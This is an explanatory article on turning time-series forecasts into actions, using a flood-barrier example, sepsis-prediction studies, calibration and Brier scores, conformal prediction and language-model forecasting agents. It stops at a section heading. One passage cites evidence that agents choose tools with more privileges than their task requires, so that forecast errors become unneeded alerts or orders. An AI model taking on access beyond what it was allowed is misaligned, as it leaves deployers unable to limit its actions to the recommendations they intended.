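# Acting on Automated Forecasts: Decision Support from Time Series and the Risks of Wrong Predictions

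## How a forecast becomes a recommended action

Forecast-based decision support is software that predicts an event from a stream of measurements and recommends what to do before it happens. The measurements form a time series, which is a quantity measured repeatedly over time, such as the level of a river every ten minutes, a patient's heart rate, the hourly load on a power grid, or the daily sales of a product. River authorities use such software to decide when to close flood gates, hospitals use it to decide which patient a doctor should see first, and retailers use it to decide how much to order.

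A good forecast does not guarantee a good action, because someone must still decide which event matters, how likely it must be before anyone acts, what to do about it, and who may overrule the advice. These decisions have little to do with prediction. A hypothetical flood barrier illustrates them.

### The barrier and the chain

A town has a barrier across its river. Closing it for a day costs 10,000. If the river rises above 4.0 m while the barrier is open, the town loses 100,000, and closing it in time prevents that loss. The river rises above 4.0 m on 10 of the 200 days in the flood season. The base rate, meaning the chance of a flood on a day when the operators have no information specific to that day, is therefore 5%.

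Two policies need no forecast. Never closing the gates costs the town 1,000,000 a season, and closing them every day costs 2,000,000. With perfect forecasts, the town would close the gates only on the 10 flood days and spend 100,000, so a forecasting system can save it at most 900,000 a season. The actual saving depends on every step from reading the gauge to closing the gates.

| Step | At the barrier | Who decides what |
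|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Gauges record river level and rainfall | The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) chooses the gauges and the checks for faulty readings |
| Forecast distribution | A model outputs a range of possible levels for tomorrow, with probabilities | The developer chooses the model and its training data |
| Event probability | Software works out the chance of passing 4.0 m in the next 24 hours | The deployer fixes the level and the horizon (how far ahead to look); the developer writes the calculation |
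| Alert | A message goes out because the probability is above the action threshold | The deployer sets the threshold |
| Recommendation | "Close the gates by 18:00" | Developer and deployer write the rule that links an alert to an action |
| Review | A duty officer accepts, changes or rejects the advice | The reviewer |
| Action | A crew closes the gates | The crew, who may find that a gate is stuck or a ship is in the way |
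| Outcome | The river passes 4.0 m or it does not | Nobody, though the deployer decides whether to record it |

Most of the deciding happens early, and much of it looks like technical configuration. By the time the duty officer sees a screen, the deployer has already settled what counts as a flood and how likely one has to be. The residents and the shipowners appear nowhere in the right-hand column except through whatever influence they have on the deployer, and they pay for most of the errors. (Several of these roles also carry legal duties.)

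The third step, calculating the event probability, often requires interpolation because many forecasting models output quantiles, which are levels that the river should stay below with a given probability. Suppose the 80% quantile for tomorrow's peak is 3.7 m and the 90% quantile is 4.1 m. The 4.0 m mark lies three quarters of the way between them, so by linear interpolation the river has an 87.5% chance of staying below it and an event probability of 12.5%. This probability is reliable only if the system is calibrated, meaning that floods follow about one in eight such forecasts.

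The calculation works because the quantiles describe the day's peak. It is harder if the model forecasts each hour separately, because the river could pass 4.0 m at any of the 24 hours. With a 10% chance in every hour, the chance for the whole day is 10% if the river passes 4.0 m either in every hour or in none, and 92% if the hours are independent. River levels change slowly, so the true chance is probably closer to 10%, but it can't be calculated from the hourly quantiles alone. Training or setting up the model to forecast the daily peak avoids the problem.

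### Four outcomes, and two that the usual count leaves out

Each day has one of four outcomes. A hit is an alert followed by a flood, and a miss is a flood without an alert. A false alarm is an alert on a day when there would have been no flood even with the gates open. A correct silence is a day with no alert and no flood. If the closed gates held back a flood, the alert counts as a hit, even though the town stayed dry and some residents will remember the alert as unnecessary.

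Here is one possible season, assuming that the crew follows every alert:

| Outcome | Days | Cost per day | Cost for the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 8 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Miss | 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| False alarm | 12 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Correct silence | 178 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 400,000 |

The system cost the town 400,000, while a system that never sent an alert would have cost 1,000,000. It did so even though 12 of its 20 alerts were false and it was right on only 186 of 200 days, or 93%, compared with 95% for the system that sent no alerts. These percentages count a miss and a false alarm equally, but here a miss costs ten times as much.

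The four-way count also compares only alerts with floods and leaves out what people did in between. Suppose the alert goes out half an hour before the water arrives, but the gates take longer than that to close. Or suppose the crew closes the gates at noon and reopens them at midnight, and the river peaks at five in the morning, still within the forecast's 24 hours. Both days count as hits, but the town pays for both the closure and the flood, 110,000 each time, which is more than it pays for a miss. If two of the eight hits in the table went this way, the season would cost 600,000, but the first column would not change.

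The crew of a flood barrier needs enough lead time, the interval between the alert and the event, to close the gates. On the Thames in London, forecasters can see dangerous conditions up to 36 hours ahead, and the operators close the gates just after low tide, about four hours before the surge peaks, according to *The Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency's guide. A correct forecast that came three hours before the peak would be too late for the normal closing time.

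The other hidden failure is recommending the wrong action for a correctly forecast event. For example, a system may forecast a flood correctly and in good time, but recommend sending pumps to the low road when the gates needed closing. Checking only the forecast will not reveal this error.

### What does the forecasting

Statistical models are the oldest forecasting tools in use and are still hard to beat on simple problems. They fit trends, seasons and recent changes to the history of a series. They need little computation, but Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), who argue for a different approach in *Chronos-2*, note that these models struggle to learn from very large datasets or to handle many related series together.

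That approach is the time-series foundation model, a large model that developers train once on many series and can then use to forecast new ones without further training. Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It takes in up to 8,192 past time steps, along with related series such as rainfall, and forecasts up to 1,024 steps ahead. Google's equivalent, TimesFM, could use only the history of the series it was forecasting as of version 2.5, from September 2025. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes its successor, released in August 2026, which handles several series at once and ranked ahead of Chronos-2 on three public benchmarks.

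The town cannot judge much about how well a model will forecast its own river from a rank averaged over many tasks. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on 1,582 German river catchments, using a score on which 1.0 is a perfect match with the observed flow. The model reached a median of 0.15 from the river's own history alone and 0.68 with weather data, a striking result for a model that had never trained on a river. A specialist model trained on the German catchments reached 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it only after some further training on the same data. A deployer with years of local records should probably use them. A river forecast also usually depends on a weather forecast for the days ahead, which might come from a specialist model such as WeatherNext 3. Google released that model in August 2026, and it starts afresh from new observations every hour.

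The two foundation models cover different ranges of quantiles, which matters for rare events. TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, while those of Chronos-2 extend from 1% to 99%. When 4.0 m lies above TimesFM-3's highest quantile, the operators can tell only that the chance of a flood is below 10%, not whether it is 9% or 0.1%. With a base rate of 5%, this will happen on most days. Closing the barrier costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, so closing is worthwhile once the chance of a flood exceeds about 10%, which is at the edge of TimesFM-3's range.

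### What language models add

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, calls other software and uses the results in its next steps. In forecasting, that software can be one of the models above. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built at the travel company Trip.com. It calls TimesFM for a first forecast of daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route, looks up holidays and data from earlier years, and then edits the forecast using a short list of operations, such as scaling the values for a range of dates or replacing those for single days. The agent cannot overwrite the original forecast, and every edit is logged with the evidence for it.

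Over the Spring Festival holiday of February 2026, forecasts from TimesFM alone were off by 263% on average. Those from Prophet, a statistical model with a holiday calendar, were off by 156%, and the agent's by 33%. These figures cover only one route and one holiday. TimesFM also had no calendar, so part of the agent's improvement over it comes from knowing when the festival falls.

In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues see the best case for language models when useful evidence is available in text but not yet reflected in the numbers. Examples include a policy announcement, an outbreak report or, for the barrier, a notice that a dam upstream will release water tomorrow. An agent can fetch such a notice, call a specialist model and revise the forecast as news comes in. But they find no established advantage for language models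 over specialised models in extending a series of numbers into the future.

The experiments that Xu and colleagues review give conflicting results on whether language models improve forecasts. In 2024 Mingtian Tan and colleagues removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. In 2026 Xin Qiu and colleagues ran a larger re-evaluation, found that the language model did contribute, and attributed the earlier result to too small a test. The two teams used different protocols, and Xu and colleagues want a comparison that holds the data, tuning and surrounding software fixed. The survey also covers work by Huu Hiep Nguyen and colleagues, who found systems in which arbitrary filler text raised accuracy as much as relevant text did, so the meaning of the text cannot have caused the improvement in those systems. For now, it seems sensible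 to use a numerical model for the numbers and a language model only when there is text relevant to the event.

Agents are now going beyond forecasting to recommend actions. An early study, *From Prediction to Prescription*, used GPT-4 to turn signs of faults in linear actuators (devices that push or pull in a straight line) into maintenance advice. *SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on responding to weather hazards. Its 600 questions draw on extreme weather in the United States in 2021 and cover four steps: identifying the hazard, predicting where and when it will strike, estimating the damage, and choosing the response. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best agent averaged 0.443 on the separate steps. Prediction was the hardest, with a best score of 0.285. When agents had to take one event through all four steps, the best score was 0.379.

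The models in this test were among their makers' cheaper ones, so stronger models may score higher. The agent with the best damage estimates on the full chain (0.305) had the worst response score of the nine agents (0.332). Across the 24 full chains that Ni and colleagues ran with their best agent, those with better results on the first two steps also tended to have better damage estimates (a rank correlation of 0.59). The correlation between the first three steps and the final decision was only about 0.25, which could easily be chance with 24 cases. Choosing the action seems to be a separate skill that needs to be tested separately.

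### Informing, recommending, acting

Systems also differ in how many of the steps from forecast to action the software handles before a person takes over. Some only issue warnings, without prescribing a response. For example, Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for public works and water, issues early warnings of storms and high water so that water authorities can act, as it explains in UN Ocean Prediction's *Operational Ocean Forecasting System Halls*.

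Other systems recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. At the Thames Barrier, the Duty Controller makes the final decision to close, guided by a matrix that combines tide height, surge size and river flow. No single water level triggers a closure. A forecaster on the team, writing for the Environment Agency (2015), explained that forecasters watch the tides around the clock and supply the information, but do not decide whether to close the barrier.

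Some systems act on forecasts automatically. The Maeslant Barrier near Rotterdam closes by itself when the predicted water level exceeds 3.0 m above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 m at Dordrecht. No one has to approve the closure, although a team watches and can step in, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*. CGI, the company that built the control software, reports that the responsible ministry thought it safer to let a computer decide, on the grounds that people get one decision in every 1,000 wrong. That figure doesn't account for the rate at which the software, its gauges and its forecasts fail. Operators' lack of practice may be another reason to automate the decision. The Thames Barrier closed 221 times against floods between 1982 and November 2025, about five times a year. The Maeslant Barrier was finished in 1997 and first closed in 2007, so a crew would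 have gained little experience from the job in those ten years.

At both barriers, people deliberately chose how far to automate one piece of machinery. With a language-model agent, the degree of automation can change almost unnoticed. An agent that drafts a warning for the duty officer is recommending. Once someone gives it access to a system that sends warnings, places orders or moves gates, it can act, even though the model and the forecast are unchanged. Xu and colleagues warn that such broad permissions can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary alert or order, and they cite evidence that agents pick tools with more privileges than the task requires. A deployer who wants an agent only to recommend has to withhold the permissions that would let it act.

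## Defining the event and checking its forecast

To check a forecast, we need to define the event exactly enough that two people reading the same records would agree on whether it happened. "The river floods" is too vague, but "The town gauge passes 4.0 m at any time in the next 24 hours" specifies a place, a level and a period. Some events also need a minimum duration. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) counted an episode of low blood pressure only when a patient's mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) stayed below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Without that minimum, every brief dip would count as an event, and an alarm could score well by predicting dips that no doctor would treat.

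The forecast horizon can affect how good a system looks as much as the model does. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, sells a model that every 15 minutes scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the current version at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the University of Michigan, about 2% of the scores above the alert threshold came from patients who developed sepsis within four hours, and 13% of those same scores came from patients who developed it at some point in their stay. A nurse choosing patients for a watch list can use the longer horizon, but a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics immediately needs the shorter one.

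General tests of forecasting models often don't account for this. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built a test collection named TIME, point out that older collections often use forecasts of 720 steps whatever the series measures, which is 30 days for hourly data but 60 years for monthly data.

A horizon of 24 hours includes floods that start in ten minutes. If the crew needs four hours of lead time to close the gates, the town can define the event as a flood that begins between 4 and 24 hours from now, or it can keep the simpler definition and count any alert with less than four hours' notice as a miss.

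### How Epic's sepsis model got its label

Developers train a model on past cases, each labeled with whether the event happened and, ideally, when. The model learns to predict the label, which may not quite match the event users care about.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic labeled sepsis cases using billing codes alone, according to a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. These codes reflect what the hospital diagnosed and charged for, but they are a poor guide to the hour a patient became ill. The researcher added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

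The disagreement made a large difference. In 2021 the Michigan team published a test that used criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and from Medicare. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them involving sepsis. According to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and sent alerts for 18% of all stays.

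Studies of such models usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the 2021 test, the AUROC was 0.63. It does not measure the share of cases that the system catches or the share of alerts that are right, though press reports often treat it as a percentage of accuracy.

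Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the model's performance depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, each time including fewer of its predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
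|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row doesn't measure forecasting, because it includes scores from after the sepsis had begun. The middle row isn't a fair test either, because in 85% of the sepsis stays a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply) before the patient met the criteria, and antibiotics were one of the model's inputs. Statisticians call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain traces of the answer. Without those traces, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts followed by the event, was 5%, and 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis, so the alerts gave doctors no useful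 information.

Leakage may not explain the whole fall. Less data is available early in a stay, with a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no input that depended on a doctor's orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further. Counting a lactate test as a sign of treatment is also strict, since a doctor may order one without strongly suspecting sepsis. But when Kamran and colleagues removed only the predictions made after the first order for antibiotics or fluids, Epic's AUROC was still just 0.55. Epic replied through Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients.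 That reply concerns the benefit of the alerts and does not address the finding about their timing.

### What the later version achieves

These figures no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to version 2, which Epic released in 2022. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Its label is Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1.

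Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order. The flaw that Kamran and colleagues found in version 1 is therefore mostly gone in version 2.

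False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so no hospital can safely copy another's. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

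Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 in silent running, on live data but without showing the scores to clinicians. Alerts therefore could not have prompted the orders that count towards a diagnosis, as they could have in the four-system study. They also applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89, the CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 and 0.85, and a definition based on Medicare's quality rules gave 2,366 and 0.94. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, note that no single definition is a gold standard. Nobody can therefore say which AUROC is right, so the deployer has to pick the definition that fits the decision.

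Dutta and colleagues conclude that version 2 did not perform significantly worse when they kept only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, as marked by blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

The new label, Sepsis-3, may mark onset too late. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians written descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In silent running, version 2 reached its alert threshold a median of 3.4 hours before onset. If the survey reflects practice, many of these alerts would come after a careful doctor had acted. The lead times over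 actual orders at the four health systems suggest that clinicians act later in practice than they said they would, but a survey based on eight written cases cannot settle the question.

Evaluators must also decide what to count. A hospital patient gets a new score every 15 minutes, and most studies reduce the series to its highest value. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did this for 31,951 stays in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* and found an AUROC of 0.86. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. Ward staff could not select scores this way, because they would have to know in advance who will develop sepsis and when.

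They then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm often blocked a later true alert.

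Other teams that counted every score reported higher AUROCs. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a twelve-hour horizon. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version without local retraining, which probably explains some of the gap. They also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so their figure did not benefit from most sepsis appearing soon after arrival.

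### From a range of levels to a chance of flooding

With the event settled, the software has to turn the forecast distribution into one probability. Suppose the model's distribution for tomorrow's peak is a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 m and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.3 m. The flood mark is 0.4 m above the mean, or 1.33 standard deviations:

(4.0 − 3.6) / 0.3 = 1.33

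About 9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the event probability is about 9%. This is just under the 10% at which closing the barrier becomes worthwhile, so a small bias in the mean could reverse the advice.

The probability also depends on the shape of the curve. River levels rarely follow a bell curve exactly, and large surprises are usually more common than it allows. A curve with the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom) gives a 6.6% chance of passing 4.0 m, which is lower than the bell curve's estimate. At 4.5 m its estimate is higher, at 0.7% compared with 0.1% for the bell curve. A curve that fits well at ordinary levels can therefore be wrong by a factor of five about the chance of the worst floods.

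The town can also estimate the probability without choosing a curve. Weather forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the town can feed the rainfall from each run into its river model. If the river passes 4.0 m in 5 of 50 runs, the event probability is 10%. With 50 runs, the probability can change only in steps of two percentage points. Runs from the same model also tend to be too similar, which makes the forecast look more certain than it is. With either method, the town has to compare the probabilities with what the river did.

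### Calibration and the Brier score

To check calibration, the town groups past days by their forecast probability of flooding and compares that probability with the share of days in each group that had floods. This is harder when a group contains few days. If a calibrated system gives 40% on 20 days in a season, floods would occur on eight of them on average, but anything from four to twelve would be unsurprising, so one season cannot distinguish a true 40% from a true 30%.

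Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, they found an average gap of 0.05 between predicted and observed risk under Sepsis-3. That is five percentage points, more than the base rate of 2.9%. Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, reviewed eight sepsis systems and found that developers seldom and inconsistently reported calibration, meaning how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. They also argue that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 that reliably warns four hours earlier may be more useful than one with an AUROC of 0.93 whose alerts are late or noisy.

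A forecaster who says 5% every day of the flood season would be perfectly calibrated at the barrier but no help at all, because the forecast would never distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to make that distinction. It is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the flood came and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 9% forecast before a dry day adds 0.09² = 0.0081 to the total being averaged, and the same forecast before a flood adds 0.91² ≈ 0.83.

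The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose the true chance of a flood is *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so moving the forecast above or below that point can only worsen the expected score.

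Now take the barrier's season again, with its 8 hits, 12 false alarms and 2 misses. Here are five ways of putting numbers on its 200 days:

| Stated probabilities | Brier score, all 200 days | Brier score, 10 flood days only |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on alert days, 1% on the rest | 0.034 | 0.48 |
| 90% on alert days, 1% on the rest | 0.059 | 0.20 |
| 5% every day | 0.048 | 0.90 |
| 0% every day | 0.050 | 1.00 |
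| 100% every day | 0.950 | 0.00 |

The forecasters in the top two rows alert on the same days and rank the days identically, so they have the same AUROC and positive predictive value. Yet the one who says 90% scores worse over the season than a forecaster who never predicts a flood. A town that weighs the cost of closing against the chance of a flood needs the 40% forecast, and only a score that uses the probabilities will show the difference between the two forecasters.

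### Why flood days alone are a bad test

After a disaster, people often ask who predicted it. The right-hand column of the table shows that the forecaster who predicted a flood every day does best by this test, and that the 90% forecaster beats the 40% one. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma. If the public or a manager examines forecasts only when the event has happened, forecasters do best by exaggerating the risk rather than reporting it honestly.

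The Brier score is proper only if the days it covers were not chosen by their outcome. Picking out the flood days afterwards breaks this condition. So does a magazine article that compares weather models on last month's storm, or a supplier's presentation of the five crises its software predicted.

A town can still focus on dangerous days if it selects them using information available beforehand, such as a forecast of heavy rain. It can also score the whole distribution and give more weight to high levels. The usual score for a distribution, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every possible flood mark. Weighting the marks near 4.0 m more heavily than those near 1 m, on all days, emphasizes floods and keeps the score proper.

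An average error over a whole series can hide a failure to predict the event. Qiao and colleagues give the example of a TimesFM 2.5 forecast that missed the spikes that were the main feature of the series. Its scaled error was 0.66, which looks good because repeating earlier values would typically score about 1. If the spikes are the event, the town should measure how well the forecast predicts them.

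### Later data, leaks and simple rivals

A developer should fit a model to earlier data and test it on later data. Holding back random days for testing is a common mistake. High water lasts for several days, so if Tuesday is in the training data and Wednesday is in the test data, the training data almost contains the answer. It is safer to train on all seasons up to a certain year, test on the next, then move forward a year and repeat.

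Information from the future can still enter a test. Suppose a dam operator releases water at noon and publishes the notice at six in the evening. If a database lists the release under noon, a test forecast for one o'clock can use a notice that no one could have read yet. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the time of an event separate from the time of its publication in *CastWorld*, a set of forecasting tasks for language-model agents. They are also suspicious when a new input improves forecasts by an unusually large amount, and they inspect that input for traces of the answer, which is a good habit for any deployer.

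Rainfall data is the most likely way for future information to leak into a test of the barrier's forecasts. The archive contains the rain that fell, but on the day the operators would have had only a forecast of it. A test that feeds recorded rain to the river model therefore measures how well the system would work with a perfect weather forecast. To test the system realistically, the town needs the old weather forecasts as originally issued. If nobody kept them, the town should start saving new forecasts now.

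Time-series foundation models bring a newer risk because developers train them on large public collections that may include the test data. In response, Qiao and colleagues assembled 50 datasets that earlier test collections had rarely or never used. A single town can more simply test on readings taken after the model's release.

Every test also needs a simple baseline. At the barrier this could be the 5% base rate, or a rule such as "alert if the river is above 3.5 m and rising". An agent that edits another model's forecast should have to beat the unedited version. Pan and colleagues found that agents did not consistently recognise and submit their best drafts. *TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate numerical forecasting did not reliably carry over to questions about how an upcoming event would change a series, although the events were simulated in two of its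 four datasets. A good numerical score is therefore not enough reason to trust an agent to interpret news.

### A blood-pressure index and a plain alarm

The choice of rival forecast can decide the result of a comparison, as research on the Hypotension Prediction Index illustrates. The index warns anaesthetists of low blood pressure during surgery. Its software calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the pressure wave in a patient's artery, using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. At 85 or more the monitor sounds an alert, and if the score stays in that range for 40 seconds, a window appears that suggests treatment.

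Critics had argued that the developers' selection of cases made the index look better than it was, and that it might do little more than track the blood pressure already on the screen. Rellum and colleagues tested this with recordings from 91 patients at a Dutch hospital, made between 2018 and 2020, when clinicians could not see the index. The recordings covered 21,109 minutes and contained 448 episodes of low pressure, defined as a mean pressure below 65 mmHg. They compared the index with an ordinary alarm that sounds when mean pressure drops below a set level between 70 and 75 mmHg. An alert counted as correct only if it was still active when the episode began.

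| Alarm | Positive predictive value | Episodes missed | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% | 2.6 minutes |
| Index at 85 or more, immediate | 30.6% | 1.1% | 2.4 minutes |
| Pressure below 70, immediate | 32.1% | 1.4% | 1.8 minutes |
| Pressure below 72, immediate | 27.3% | 0.8% | 2.2 minutes |
| Pressure below 75, immediate | 20.5% | 3.0% | 3.5 minutes |
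| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% | Level with the 40-second index |

Nearly all of the index's advantage over the immediate pressure alarms came from ignoring brief dips, which a timer can do without machine learning. In the top row, about 56% of the index's alerts were right, against 20.5% to 32% for the immediate alarms. But the index had to stay high for 40 seconds before it triggered an alert, while the pressure alarm sounded at the first low reading. Without the delay, the index did no better than the plain pressure alarm. With the same delay, 50.2% of the pressure alarm's alerts were right, and it gave equally early warning and missed slightly fewer episodes.

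A gap of five percentage points remains. Rellum and colleagues give confidence intervals of only a few tenths of a point, which seems far too narrow for 91 patients, so it is hard to know whether the gap is real. They also had no record of treatments and inferred them from sudden rises in pressure. If they missed a treatment that prevented an episode, they would have counted a useful alert as false, though this would affect both alarms. The 40-second pressure alarm existed only in the analysis, since monitors did not offer it. Most randomised trials so far have found less low blood pressure among patients whose doctors used the index, but they did not compare the index with a delayed pressure alarm.

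One of the simple rivals did poorly. It extended the recent trend in a straight line, predicting the next pressure as twice the latest reading minus the one before it. With readings five minutes apart, it missed 96% of episodes, because blood pressure fluctuates and a small rise just before the drop is enough to make the line slope upwards.

### Error bands from past errors

Some models output a single number with no distribution. Conformal prediction puts a band around that number, using the model's errors on past data it had not trained on. Suppose the town has 199 days of such data. It sorts the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest and, for a 90% band, picks the one at position (199 + 1) × 0.9 = 180. If that error is 0.5 m, a forecast of 3.6 m gets a band from 3.1 to 4.1 m.

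The same list can supply an event probability. With a forecast of 3.6 m, the river floods only if the forecast is more than 0.4 m too low. If that happened on 17 of the 199 days, the chance is roughly 18 in 200, or 9%. (The extra one is for the new day.)

The method guarantees that the band will contain the true level at least 90% of the time, whatever the model and the shape of its errors, as long as the new day is exchangeable with the old ones. This means that the new day could have come from anywhere in the record and the order of the days makes no difference. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its bands will be wide.

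Developers also use conformal prediction to let a system withhold a forecast. COMPOSER, one of the sepsis systems that Singla and colleagues reviewed, can use it to return "indeterminate" instead of a risk score, which reduces false alarms. Its developers tested it on 515,720 patients and reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events because it is an average over all days. In a 200-day season with 10 flood days, a 90% band may miss on 20 days, so it could be wrong on every flood day and still meet its guarantee. This is plausible because models tend to make their largest errors at extreme levels, where they have the fewest examples.

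The town could calculate a separate band for dangerous days, say those with a forecast above 3.5 m, but it would have little data. With ten such days in the record, a 95% band would need the eleventh smallest of ten errors, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide band has the guarantee. A finite band requires at least 19 such days, and with exactly 19, its width depends entirely on the largest error.

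Changing conditions also undermine the guarantee, because past errors stop being a guide to new ones. Dredging the river, a new dam upstream or a wetter climate would all have this effect. Improvements to the forecast can too. If the town switches its rainfall input to an AI weather model such as WeatherNext 3, its list of past errors still reflects the old weather forecasts. The bands could be too wide or too narrow until the town rebuilds the list, ideally by running the new model on past seasons.

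Some versions of the method widen the band after each miss and narrow it after each success. Over a long period, this brings the band's average coverage back to the stated level even when conditions change. But the band widens only after a miss, so in a town with ten flood days a season, the first few floods may fall outside it.

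## Choosing the probability at which to act

Once the town has a calibrated probability of a flood, it must choose the probability at which to close the gates. A flood costs the town ten times as much as a closure, so this threshold should be far below 50%.

### The cost-loss rule

Let *p* be the event probability, *C* the cost of acting, and *L* the loss that acting would prevent. If the gates stay open, the town loses *pL* on average. If they close, it pays *C* whether or not the flood comes. Closing is therefore cheaper when

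*pL* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*L*

The cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is 10,000/100,000 at the barrier, or 10%. When the event probability is 12.5%, leaving the gates open costs 12,500 on average and closing them costs 10,000, so the crew should close them. At 9%, leaving them open costs only 9,000 on average, so they should stay open. Weather forecasters have used this reasoning for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

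*L* is the loss that closing the barrier prevents, which may be less than the loss the flood causes. If some water gets around the barrier and closing it prevents only 60% of the damage, *L* is 60,000 and the threshold rises to 10,000/60,000, or 16.7%.

Acting on a high risk can bring little benefit. Suppose the forecast gives a 90% chance of a flood so large that it would pour over the closed gates, and closing them would prevent only a tenth of the damage. Closing them saves 9,000 on average and costs 10,000, so it isn't worthwhile. On a day with a 15% chance of an ordinary flood, closing them saves 15,000 on average for the same cost. A system that ranked the two days by risk would put the first day higher, even though closing the gates is worthwhile only on the second. Hospitals have the same problem when the patient with the highest predicted risk of death is one whom no treatment can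 help. The deployer also needs an estimate of what the action achieves, which a model that forecasts only the event does not provide.

### A season at three thresholds

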